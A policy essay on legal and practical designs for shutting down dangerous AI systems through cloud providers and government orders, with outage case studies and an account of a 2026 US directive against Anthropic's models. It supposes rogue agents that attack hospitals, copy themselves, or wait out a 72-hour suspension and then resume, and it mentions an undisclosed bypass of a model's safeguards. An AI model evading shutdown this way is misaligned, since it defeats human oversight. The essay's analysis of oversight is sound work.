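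In *Why We Terminated Daily Stormer*, Prince wrote that Cloudflare's contract let it drop any customer at its "sole discretion". The tipping point for dropping the site was its operators' claim that the company secretly shared their ideology. He then explained why he thought the decision was dangerous.

Prince's main concern was due process, which he thought more important here than freedom of speech. In his view, people should be able to know a system's rules in advance, and decisions should be public and not arbitrary. He wrote that courts, legislators and law enforcement had a political legitimacy to restrict content that companies lacked. Cloudflare handled about 10% of internet requests at the time, and he expected that a few networks of that size would eventually decide what could be online.

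Prince also worried about who would take advantage of the decision. The first people to ask Cloudflare to drop the site were hackers who wanted to knock it offline themselves. Cloudflare had been publishing a statement that it had never removed a customer because of political pressure, and he thought it would now be harder to refuse a government that wanted a website gone.

EFF also called the takedown a dangerous precedent (Morris, 2017, *Daily Stormer Takedown Is 'Dangerous' for Free Speech, Says Electronic Frontier Foundation*). Despite Prince's doubts, Cloudflare dropped another site, the message board 8chan, two years later. This time Prince appealed to the rule of law to explain the company's policy (*Terminating Service for 8Chan*).

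The comparison with AI has limits. In 2013 Prince had defended his neutrality by writing, "A website is speech. It is not a bomb" (later quoted by Quartz). An AI agent that is breaking into hospitals is closer to a bomb, so a provider that stops it is unlikely to be suppressing anyone's opinions. But due process matters just as much in both cases. A business that runs an agent needs to know what will get it cut off, and a chief executive's loss of patience is no better a reason for disconnecting an agent than for disconnecting a website.

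### What the firms can say in reply

A company can reply, as Brad Smith of Microsoft did, that it is free to choose its customers. Lazar's theory leaves some room for this, since he accepts in a footnote that when people act within a domain that is properly theirs to control, it is enough that they made the decision, however they made it. Declining a new customer usually falls within that domain. Cutting off a running system that a hospital depends on is harder to defend this way, because much of the effect falls on people outside the business relationship. The law already reflects this difference by giving electricity utilities a duty to serve.

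Customers also consented to suspension by accepting a contract that allowed it. This is a good answer to a customer who calls the suspension an unfair surprise. It is less convincing when a small business clicked to accept terms it could not negotiate, and it does not apply to the hospital's patients, who never agreed to the contract.

Competition may also limit a firm's power. Parler found another host within weeks of losing AWS. But the number of alternatives depends on the service. Quartz pointed out in 2017 that the Daily Stormer would have had countless web hosts to choose from, but only a few companies had enough servers to absorb a concerted attack. A company that runs a small AI model can rent machines almost anywhere, while a developer that needs tens of thousands of advanced chips has few suppliers. Easy switching also helps dangerous agents escape shutdown.

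The best reply is that someone who can prevent a disaster doesn't need a mandate. For example, a person doesn't have to be elected to press the stop button on an escalator. The common law has a similar rule, public necessity, which can excuse a person who damages someone else's property to prevent a public disaster, such as a spreading fire. Lazar also accepts that unaccountable power may sometimes be the only way to achieve something important enough to justify it, as when a threat is grave and urgent, though he says such emergencies should be rare.

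Perez explains that the escalator is an easy case because the danger is obvious, recognising it takes no expertise, and pressing the button is generally safe. The case of a suspected rogue agent may differ on all three points. The operator in the timetable has only a few complaints to go on, and disconnecting the servers could hurt people who rely on them.

The bystander argument therefore works for a provider that has strong evidence of imminent harm and no time to ask anyone else. It weakens as the evidence gets thinner or the suspension longer. It also justifies only a single act, not a standing policy. A company that monitors its customers, writes its own rules about dangerous AI and trains staff to enforce them is acting as a small regulator rather than a bystander, and people can fairly ask who authorised it.

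### The June 2026 directive to Anthropic

Critics of private power usually want an elected government to decide instead. The US government made such a decision in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to restrict two of its models.

Anthropic had released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work, while Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, told officials that it had found a way around Fable's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

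NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, citing Politico, reported that senior officials first spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A source at the company told Axios that at 1 p.m. on Friday the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" that it did not describe.

The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access, including those who lived in the United States or worked for the company. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

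Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. According to the statement, Anthropic had seen a demonstration of the technique, which found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any trick. The company argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt the release of new models. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

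The government's supporters described a much more serious problem. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that the technique made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). But Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

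On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government withdrew the controls entirely on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable was back online on 1 July.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the filter would also flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the most worrying result in Amazon's report, a demonstration of how to exploit one vulnerability. That supports Anthropic's view of the technique, though Anthropic ran the tests itself and the government has not published the evidence it relied on.

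### The legal basis for the order

The government never published the letter, but Bloomberg obtained it and published it on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that it was an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department confidentially tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter cited two legal provisions. One allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other covers exports that might end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

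Neither clearly fits. The military intelligence provision applies to particular countries, while the order covered every foreign national. It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the user receives answers but never the weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had issued three advisory opinions treating remote use of cloud software as outside its export rules. In January the House had passed a bill to extend those rules to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the department lacked this power.

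Rozenshtein was more sympathetic. Before the letter leaked, he wrote that the government had a plausible legal framework, partly because a model's answers might themselves count as controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyber weapon. But he called the directive a "standardless export letter" and wanted Congress to set standards and a process for restricting advanced models.

### Whether secret grounds weaken an order

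The objection that nobody had elected the decision-maker did not apply to the directive, at least for Americans, who can vote out a president and whose representatives can question officials. In July members of a congressional committee asked Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, about the letter. He told them that other departments had not reviewed it and did not need to, S&P Global reported. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that applied equally to everyone.

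However, the order targeted foreigners, who cannot vote in American elections. An elected government's authority over its own citizens does not give it the same authority over everyone else who depends on the system. A business in Toronto that used Fable had no more say over the Commerce Department than over Anthropic. Hogg (2026), in *Anthropic's AI shutdown and the risk to Canada's data centres*, argued that the American off-switch had become an investment risk for Canadian provinces counting on data centres.

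The government explained its order poorly. AWS had at least told Parler which posts it objected to. Anthropic received a letter with legal citations but no specific facts, and learned about the alleged flaw from conversations. The company had some chance to respond, since it talked to officials before and after they decided on export controls. But the government told Anthropic's customers nothing, and most could not have known that a decision was coming.

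A government may not be impartial either. When the June order arrived, Anthropic was already suing the administration for blacklisting it, and Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that personality clashes contributed to the order. Pentagon head Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls. None of this proves that the security concern was invented, and Kessler said the department acted on its own evaluation of the risk. But outsiders cannot tell whether the order was justified or vindictive without the evidence.

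Officials sometimes have good reasons for secrecy, because attackers can copy a published working method for bypassing a model's safeguards. That justifies withholding technical details from the public for a while, but not from a judge or the company that has to fix the flaw. It does not justify hiding the law that the government is relying on, since a citation to a statute helps no attacker. An order is considerably more legitimate than a provider's private decision if its legal basis is public and a court can examine the evidence. If officials disclose neither the legal basis nor the evidence, the order's main advantage over a private decision is that voters might later punish the people who issued it, and voters can't easily do that when they don't know why it was issued.

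The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reached a similar conclusion about the government's earlier blacklisting of Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026) held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and had denied it due process. The dispute began when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In February and March 2026, the administration declared the company a "supply chain risk", told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

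The judge held that, unless there was a genuine emergency, officials had to notify the company, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond before acting. A general appeal to national security was not enough. The case also shows how a hearing can prevent mistakes. The government wrongly assumed in its memorandum that Anthropic could disable its models in the middle of a military operation. The company has no access to the models once the military has deployed them, and it could have explained this if asked.

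The Pentagon was in effect raising its own version of the legitimacy objection, since it did not want a private company to be able to switch off something the armed forces relied on. Hegseth had told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. A government can reasonably want that, and it can get it by choosing another supplier. The court objected to the punishment that went beyond that choice.

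The ruling would not require a hearing before every AI shutdown, because it accepts that the government can act first in urgent cases, such as when it freezes suspected terrorists' money before they can move it. The same reasoning would probably cover an agent that is copying itself. The Fable order is harder to justify as urgent, because officials had spent a day negotiating and probably had time to write down their reasons. Fortune (2026) expected the government to contest the ruling, and other judges may be more deferential. In a parallel case, an appeals court had earlier refused to pause the supply-chain label, describing Anthropic's potential loss as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*).

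### When officials ask instead of ordering

Because Anthropic refused to withdraw Fable voluntarily, the government had to write a letter, which journalists could publish, lawyers could criticise and a customer could challenge. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable, sued on 23 June, arguing that it had a contractual right to use the model and that the government had exceeded its powers, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). If Anthropic had agreed on Friday morning to withdraw the model, Legion would still have lost access, but there might have been no order to challenge.

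American courts have dealt with this problem for decades in cases about speech. In the early 1960s, a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. It could not ban books, but it reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecutions, and police officers visited to ask how they had responded. One distributor stopped selling the listed books. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that this informal pressure was unconstitutional censorship.

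The Court applied the same rule in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran New York's financial regulator. The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, alleged that she had offered to go easy on the insurer Lloyd's over other violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices unanimously let the case continue. According to Faegre Drinker, a law firm, the Court held that Vullo was free to criticise the group but could not threaten companies she regulated in order to suppress its advocacy. The First Amendment Encyclopedia quotes Justice Sonia Sotomayor as saying that an official "cannot do indirectly what she is barred from doing directly".

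This rule would give a suspended AI customer only limited help. It protects speech, so it would not cover a customer suspended because its agent was attacking hospitals. It would matter more if officials asked a cloud provider to suspend a developer for criticising them. The customer would also have to link the suspension to pressure from officials. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit over government pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs had not shown a close enough link between that pressure and the companies' decisions. That link would be hard to prove if the provider already had its own reasons to suspend the customer.

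A safe harbor could make this problem worse. Suppose an official with no power to order a shutdown tells a cloud provider that a customer's AI agent looks dangerous. The provider depends on the official's department for licences and contracts, so it suspends the customer. The customer sues the provider, but the safe harbor blocks the claim because the provider honestly believed the warning. The customer then sues the government, which answers that it only shared information and the provider made its own decision. The official has obtained a shutdown that no law authorised, and the customer may have no legal remedy.

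Discretion without a safe harbor carries some of the same risk. The AWS contract already lets the company terminate service at a government's request, and the damages cap leaves the customer little to recover in a lawsuit. Giving officials the power to issue orders doesn't solve the problem either, because a request is more persuasive when the official could follow it with an order. Vullo's alleged threat would have meant little if she had not been a regulator. The legal scholar Jack Balkin argues that governments increasingly control speech through the companies that run digital infrastructure, partly because those companies have less reason than the speaker to resist. A cloud provider has a similarly weak incentive to fight the government for one customer.

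The June episode suggests how this could work with AI. Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released its next model to a small group of partners first because the government had asked it to, though no order required this. But Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process for new models, S&P Global reported. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) questioned how voluntary that process was, and a person familiar with the events described it to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime".

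Lawmakers could close most of this gap by making sure officials' requests are disclosed. A safe harbor could require the provider to record any contact it had with officials before a suspension and tell the customer about it once it is safe. If an official asked for the suspension, the law could treat the request as an order, so the official would need legal authority and the customer could challenge it in court. Officials could still share threat intelligence, but they would have to put their names on any request to suspend a customer.

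### Which objections each option answers

| Objection | Firms decide | Safe harbor | Government order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody elected the decision-maker | Answered only in a real emergency | Partly answered, because elected lawmakers set the conditions | Answered for citizens, but not for people abroad |
| People affected get no reasons or appeal | Depends on the firm and its contract | Answered for customers if the law requires notice and lets them ask a court to restore service | Answered only if the law requires reasons and court review |
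| The decision-maker has a stake in the case | Not answered | Partly answered by excluding attacks on rivals, but firms can still go easy on partners | Removes the commercial stake, but officials may have political ones |
| Someone could use the power arbitrarily | Contracts and competition impose some limits | Conditions in the statute replace some of the lawsuits that would have limited the firm | Courts can limit it if they see the evidence |
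| Officials could act through the firm | Not answered | Made worse unless the law covers official requests | Not answered if officials can still ask informally first |

Leaving the decision to firms is easiest to defend when a provider follows a published rule and shuts a system down for a few hours to stop an obvious attack, and hardest when a provider with few competitors shuts down an important system for a long time on evidence nobody else has seen.

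A safe harbor has a better democratic basis, since a legislature has decided which suspensions deserve protection. But it also increases firms' power by blocking lawsuits, one of the few ways outsiders can hold them to account. Lawmakers should therefore ask firms for something in return, such as written reasons and an independent review.

A government order has the strongest claim to legitimacy, but only if a law authorizes it and officials show their evidence to someone who can overrule them. The June directive did poorly by that standard. Still, it was a letter signed by a cabinet secretary, which gave people a way to object that a quiet phone call to a cloud provider would not have.

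A capability duty raises far fewer of these objections, because a law can require data centres to keep accurate records and test their disconnection procedures without specifying whom they should disconnect. The duty does make misuse easier, since a provider that can isolate a dangerous customer in minutes can isolate an unpopular one just as quickly. Anyone who uses the procedures should therefore have to leave a record each time.

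## What happens when a shutdown is a mistake

A provider that can isolate any customer within minutes will sometimes isolate the wrong one. There is no public record of how often this happens, or of anyone disconnecting a data centre over a suspected rogue agent. The closest evidence comes from cloud customers who suddenly lost service for other reasons.

### Three sudden losses of service

On 19 May 2026, Google Cloud suspended the account of Railway, a company that hosts software for other businesses. *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026), Railway's own account, attributes the suspension to an automated action that covered many accounts and included Railway's by mistake, without warning. Google restored access to the account 19 minutes after Railway's monitoring raised its first alarm, but the outage lasted about eight hours because storage, machines and network connections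 each had to be repaired separately.

Railway also used servers at AWS and some of its own, and those kept running. But the program that routed visitors' traffic to them was on Google's machines. Once the saved routes expired, nobody could reach the other servers either. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026) reported that Railway's 3 million users could not retrieve their database backups during the outage.

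The other two cases were faults, in which nobody decided to cut anyone off. In May 2024 Google accidentally deleted part of the computing environment of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) explains that the deletion affected one of the fund's private clouds and left its account intact, though people often describe it as the deletion of the account. Google staff had left a field blank when they set up the private cloud in 2023. The system filled in a one-year term that nobody knew about and deleted the private cloud when the year ended. It sent no warning because it warned customers only about deletions they had requested.

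CyberInsider reported that more than 620,000 UniSuper members could not use their accounts for over a week. TechSpot wrote that the full outage lasted from 2 to 15 May and that UniSuper had also lost its backups at Google. Google disputes the claim about the backups, and says that those in the same region survived and helped speed the recovery.

The AWS outage of October 2025 began with two automated programs that maintained the internet address records for an Amazon database service. One was running late and overwrote a new record with an old one. The other then deleted the old record, which left the service with no address. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), the company repaired the address in under three hours but took almost 12 more hours to clear up the resulting failures in other services.

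| | UniSuper, May 2024 | AWS, October 2025 | Railway, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of event | Fault: automatic deletion | Fault: software bug | Mistaken suspension |
| Duration | About 13 days | About 14.5 hours | About 8 hours |
| Who lost service | One pension fund with more than 620,000 members | Possibly 70,000 organisations | A hosting company with 3 million users |
| Loss estimate | None from Google | $500–650 million for US companies | None from Railway |

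Insurance Edge's *Parametrix Estimates AWS Outage Costs* (2025) reports the loss estimate for AWS, which comes from Parametrix, a firm that monitors and insures cloud services. CIR Magazine's *AWS outage* reports the number of organisations, which comes from another analytics firm, CyberCube. Both firms work for the insurance industry and produced their figures within days, so the figures are rough.

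The damage from a mistaken shutdown can last longer than it takes to reverse the decision. Google reversed the Railway suspension in minutes, but the damage to the customer still lasted a night. If a law limits a suspension to a certain number of hours, those hours should run until the service works again, not just until the provider unlocks the account.

### Why a broad shutdown is dangerous in itself

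The AWS outage disrupted the payment app Venmo, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, games and doorbell cameras, which have little in common except their supplier. A hospital, a payments company and an electricity utility may likewise share one cloud region without knowing it, and shutting down that region would disrupt all of them at once.

When a shutdown hits many organisations at once, each one's problems make the others' harder to handle. A hospital that can't open patient records has to divert ambulances, but a neighbouring hospital may have lost the same records system. A utility may keep its power lines running from local equipment but lose the software that receives fault reports and sends out repair crews. During the AWS outage, people who phoned businesses using Amazon's call-centre service heard busy tones or silence, and for nearly three hours AWS customers could not open support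 cases to report problems.

None of the three cases shows what happens to patients. The closest example is a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and led hospitals in several countries to postpone operations. Other shared networks are also fragile. On 13 November 2026, routine work on the US aviation regulator's telecommunications network appears to have helped halt American air travel, according to Claims Journal's *When AI Leaves the Screen, the Stakes Change* (2026).

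Financial markets have the same weakness. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds* notes that trading, settlement, risk calculations and market data may all depend on shared infrastructure, so closing a data centre to stop one system could create a new risk to the market. The closure also might not stop the system, because financial firms design their software to move to another site when one goes down.

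A broader shutdown should also require stronger evidence. Suppose a dangerous agent would do $1 billion of damage and a shutdown would prevent all of it. If suspending one account would cost an innocent customer $20 million, the suspension is worthwhile for society when the chance of danger is above about 2% (20 ÷ 1,020). Shutting down a whole cloud region might cost everyone else $500 million, the lower end of Parametrix's estimate for AWS. They would lose that money whether or not the suspicion was correct, so the chance of danger would have to be at least 50% (500 ÷ 1,000). An official who put the chance at 10% would therefore have a good case for suspending the account but would need far stronger evidence to close the region. These numbers are illustrative and leave out deaths and injuries, which either the agent or the shutdown could cause and which could matter more than the money.

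### Who should pay for a mistake

Suppose a provider suspends service to a payroll company for eight hours because the company's software looks like a hostile agent. The software is harmless, and the company loses $2 million. The law can leave that loss with the company, move it to the provider or spread it among taxpayers.

A safe harbor leaves the loss from a mistaken shutdown with the customer. The provider can act on early evidence, and the customer has a strong reason to arrange a backup. But the customer can't improve the provider's detection software or make its staff check the account number. Insurance may cover only part of the loss. CyberCube estimated that the AWS outage caused between $38 million and $581 million in insured losses worldwide, Claims Journal (2025) reported. The low end is less than a tenth of what Parametrix estimated US companies alone had lost. Many cyber policies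 also pay for lost business only after a waiting period of around eight to twelve hours, so they might not cover an outage like Railway's.

In theory, ordinary liability moves the loss to the provider. A provider that has to pay $2 million for a mistake will verify its evidence and build better tools for isolating customers, but it will also wait longer before acting. It can spread the cost over all its customers through slightly higher prices. Under standard cloud contracts, however, the payroll company would still bear nearly all of this loss, so the choice between a safe harbor and ordinary liability matters most for customers with negotiated contracts and for outsiders.

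Public compensation fits best when the government ordered the shutdown. The customer has suffered a loss to protect everyone, and neither the customer nor the provider made the decision. A provider that expects the government to pay its customers also has less reason to resist an order. Lieu's bill offers no compensation, while Lord Clement-Jones's amendment in Britain would let the High Court award it.

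If an agency must pay compensation for a mistaken shutdown from its own budget, its head may hesitate to stop a dangerous system because one mistake could consume the year's funds. But when a general government fund pays, the official who gives the order loses nothing by being careless. A sensible compromise might be for the general fund to pay and for the agency to publish the cost of every mistaken order, so that legislators can ask about it.

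| Who bears the loss | Effect on speed | Effect on caution | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Provider acts early | Customer prepares backups; provider has less reason to check | Falls hardest on small firms that can't afford a backup |
| Provider | Provider waits for stronger evidence | Provider invests in detection and precise controls | Strangers suffer while it waits |
| Public | Provider obeys orders quickly | Depends on whether officials answer for the cost | Customers may neglect backups or inflate their claims |

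It seems better to reserve public money for mistaken shutdown orders, leave the loss from a short, careful voluntary suspension with the customer, and make the provider pay for gross negligence. Voluntary suspensions also protect strangers, which is a reason for the public to pay for those mistakes too, but a provider would then be spending public money on its own judgment and might settle a dispute with a troublesome customer at the taxpayers' expense. Compensation should exclude customers whose systems really were dangerous, and could cover direct costs such as repairs and wages without guaranteeing lost profits.

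### When the US Constitution might require payment

The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. Courts mainly consider what the government did to the property and how heavy the burden was, rather than whether the decision was wise. An order that turns out to be mistaken therefore does not by itself entitle anyone to payment.

Two Supreme Court cases about wartime mines show the legal difference between ordering a business to close and taking it over. In 1942 the government ordered gold mines to close so that their workers and equipment could go to more useful mines. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Court held that this was not a taking requiring compensation, because the government had not occupied or used the mines. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the government had seized a coal mine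 and run it to avert a strike, and it had to pay for losses that resulted.

An order to stop an AI system looks like the gold-mine case, since the owner keeps the servers but can't use them for a while. The government would be more likely to owe money if it took over a data centre and ran its own work on the machines. It probably would not owe money for holding servers as evidence. In *AmeriSource v. United States* (2008), a federal appeals court denied compensation to an innocent company whose medicines expired while prosecutors held them for a criminal case.

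A company could still argue that a ban on using its property was so burdensome that it amounted to a taking. Under *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), courts weigh the economic damage, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the nature of the government's action. A company would almost certainly lose a takings claim over a three-day order against an agent that seemed to be attacking hospitals. It would have a better chance if an order kept its only product offline for a year, long after the danger had passed. Even then, success would be far from certain, because in 2002 the Supreme Court refused to treat a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe as automatically a taking.

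Customers are in an even weaker position. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had a valuable contract to buy steel when the government requisitioned the steelmaker's output. The Supreme Court held that the government had frustrated the contract but not taken it, and so owed the buyer nothing. If a hospital lost its cloud service because of an order to the provider, its takings claim would fail for the same reason. It could not easily sue for negligence either, because federal law generally protects the government from damages claims over officials' policy judgments. If Congress wants victims of mistaken orders to be compensated, it will have to write that into the statute.

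### Safeguards that would limit the damage

The best protection against a mistaken shutdown is to stop as little as possible. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explain that every layer of the infrastructure has both precise and blunt controls. A data-centre operator, for example, can disconnect one chip or the whole building. They advise officials to find the least disruptive measure that will halt the incident, and to decide in advance how to verify that it worked. A-Team Insight warns that without inventories of AI systems and maps of what depends on them, authorities may have to choose between leaving a dangerous system running and disabling unrelated services.

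Railway's suspension shows why providers need to know what depends on an account before they suspend it. Its account carried about 10 million services, APIs and databases, according to TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026). Providers could mark accounts that host other businesses or essential services, and require a person to approve any suspension of them. Perez notes that California's vetoed SB 1047 would have made developers consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

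Perez warns that a system that obeys anyone who plausibly asks is as easy to hijack as to halt. A data centre should therefore check that a shutdown order is genuine and that the official has the power to give it. It should check through a channel the agent can't reach, such as a return call to a number on a printed list. The operator should also confirm the target immediately before acting, because a cloud address that belonged to a rogue agent at noon may belong to a dental clinic by evening. The AWS bug involved a similar failure, in which the slow program confirmed that its record was the newest before it began but didn't check again before writing it.

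Written reasons give the customer something to answer. They can be short, stating which activity has to stop, what evidence connects it to the account, and why a milder measure would not work. Railway did not receive that much explanation. InfoQ reported that Google made no public statement about why it had suspended Railway's account. TechRadar linked the suspension to suspicious activity, while Railway's description of the incident mentions only the automated action. Without reasons, a customer can't tell whether it needs to fix something or whether it will soon be suspended again.

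Automatic expiry keeps a temporary measure from becoming permanent through neglect. Perez would end each order after a short period unless officials show again that it is necessary. Putting a time limit on the service itself is riskier for innocent users. Some researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator periodically renews their authorisation. Such chips could stop a rogue agent that nobody had noticed, but a clerical delay could also stop a hospital's system. UniSuper lost its private cloud in a similar way, when a forgotten time limit ran out and the software deleted everything.

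Review has to be fast enough to limit the harm from a mistaken shutdown. Under Lieu's bill, a company could be offline for a week before its first appeal ended. The entire Railway outage lasted eight hours, yet at least one Railway customer moved to Microsoft's cloud the next day. The quickest remedy in any of these cases was informal. Railway contacted its account manager at Google and regained access to its account seven minutes later. A small customer may not have an account manager, so providers should run an emergency desk for suspended customers, with a duty judge or independent reviewer available when the provider and customer disagree.

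Preserved records let a reviewer work out whether the suspension was justified. According to Perez, cutting the power may destroy or corrupt the logs, which is another reason to pause machines rather than unplug them. No suspension should lead to automatic deletion. Customers also need their own data, and a provider could let them download a copy while their programs remain off, unless the data is itself dangerous.

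An order should state the conditions for restarting the system and who decides whether they have been met. Perez wants both in every order, and the staged return of Anthropic's models in June 2026 shows that this can work. Restarting also needs technical planning. Railway brought machines back gradually and paused new deployments so that the backlog would not overwhelm it. AWS admits that its engineers had no established procedure for one part of their recovery and had to try several fixes. Drills should therefore cover restarting systems as well as shutting them down.

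Essential users need a fallback that works without the suspended service. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, tells organisations to plan for a shutdown, which could disrupt daily work around the world. UniSuper's backups, some managed with another company's software, helped it recover. Using several providers isn't always enough, as Railway found when one hidden dependency brought down its servers everywhere. A fallback can also defeat the purpose of a shutdown, because the automatic failover that protects a hospital can restart a dangerous agent in another region. The fallback should keep the service going by other means, such as paper records, local software or an earlier model, without starting another copy of the suspect system.

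### How the options could fit together

Lawmakers could combine the speed of private companies with the authority of public bodies by limiting how long each decision lasts. The sequence below is a proposal to test, and its time limits are guesses informed by the cases above.

| Stage | Who acts | What happens | Who bears the loss from a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any emergency | Provider | Keeps tested controls, a list of essential customers and emergency contacts | Provider pays for preparation |
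| Hours 0–12 | Provider | Suspends the smallest possible target, calls the customer and reports to an agency | Customer, unless the provider was grossly negligent |
| Hours 12–72 | Provider, with an independent reviewer's approval | Keeps the suspension in place while investigators examine the evidence | Same |
| After hour 72 | Government, subject to a court | Issues a reasoned order that expires after 14 days, or the provider restores service | Public, for customers whose systems were harmless |

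Suppose a security firm is using an AI agent to test a bank's defences with the bank's permission. At ten in the evening, the cloud provider sees what looks like a break-in and pauses the agent's machines. An hour later the firm produces its contract, and the provider calls the bank to confirm it. The firm is working again by morning and bears the cost of the lost night. If instead the bank had never heard of the firm and two hospitals had reported similar attacks, the reviewer would extend the suspension at hour 12, the agency would look for copies at other providers, and by hour 72 an official could order all the providers to act.

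Several people have proposed parts of this. SB 1047 and Lieu's bill both contained a capability duty, and the British amendments would have added regular exercises. Most of the rules for public orders, including prompt review, come from Perez, who also wants everyone who would have to cooperate in a stop to agree on a plan before deployment. Australia already increases the government's role in stages. The protected private suspension draws on safe harbors in other fields, and no published proposal appears to combine it with a public order in this way.

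A trial could begin without any new powers over real customers. Providers could open dummy accounts, some running imitation attacks and others running harmless programs that look similar, and see which ones their overnight staff suspend. They could also measure how many unrelated customers lose service, how long recovery takes and whether the agency answers calls. Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision, which these exercises would address. If recovery regularly took longer than the suspension itself, or staff paused harmless programs as often as hostile ones, lawmakers should not give providers the protection.

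*An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026) argues that the controls themselves could cause a disaster. An attacker who seized a tool for disconnecting customers could shut down hospitals without breaking into any of them. Cloud providers already have such tools, so the danger exists today, but a legal duty would lead more companies to build them and make them faster. That is a good reason to keep the controls separate at each provider, require two people to approve large shutdowns, and avoid a central button in a government office.

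Another criticism of the time limits is that an agent could behave well for 72 hours and resume its attack after the provider restores service. Lawmakers could let the provider restore the customer's data and ordinary programs while the suspected agent stays off. But if the investigation runs past the deadline, officials would still have to either order a longer shutdown on incomplete evidence or risk letting the agent resume its attack. They may respond by signing every order that reaches them near the deadline. Publishing how often reviewers and courts refuse orders would at least help show whether this happens.

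The sequence also doesn't settle when anyone should start it. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, criticises lawmakers for leaving dangerously unclear who triggers a kill switch, what it turns off and when using one is justified. The design specifies who acts and limits what they may turn off, but it specifies only roughly when they should act, because engineers will disagree about whether acting on a 5% suspicion is prudent or an overreaction. Results from the dummy accounts could help set a threshold, but only for the kinds of agent the testers thought to imitate.
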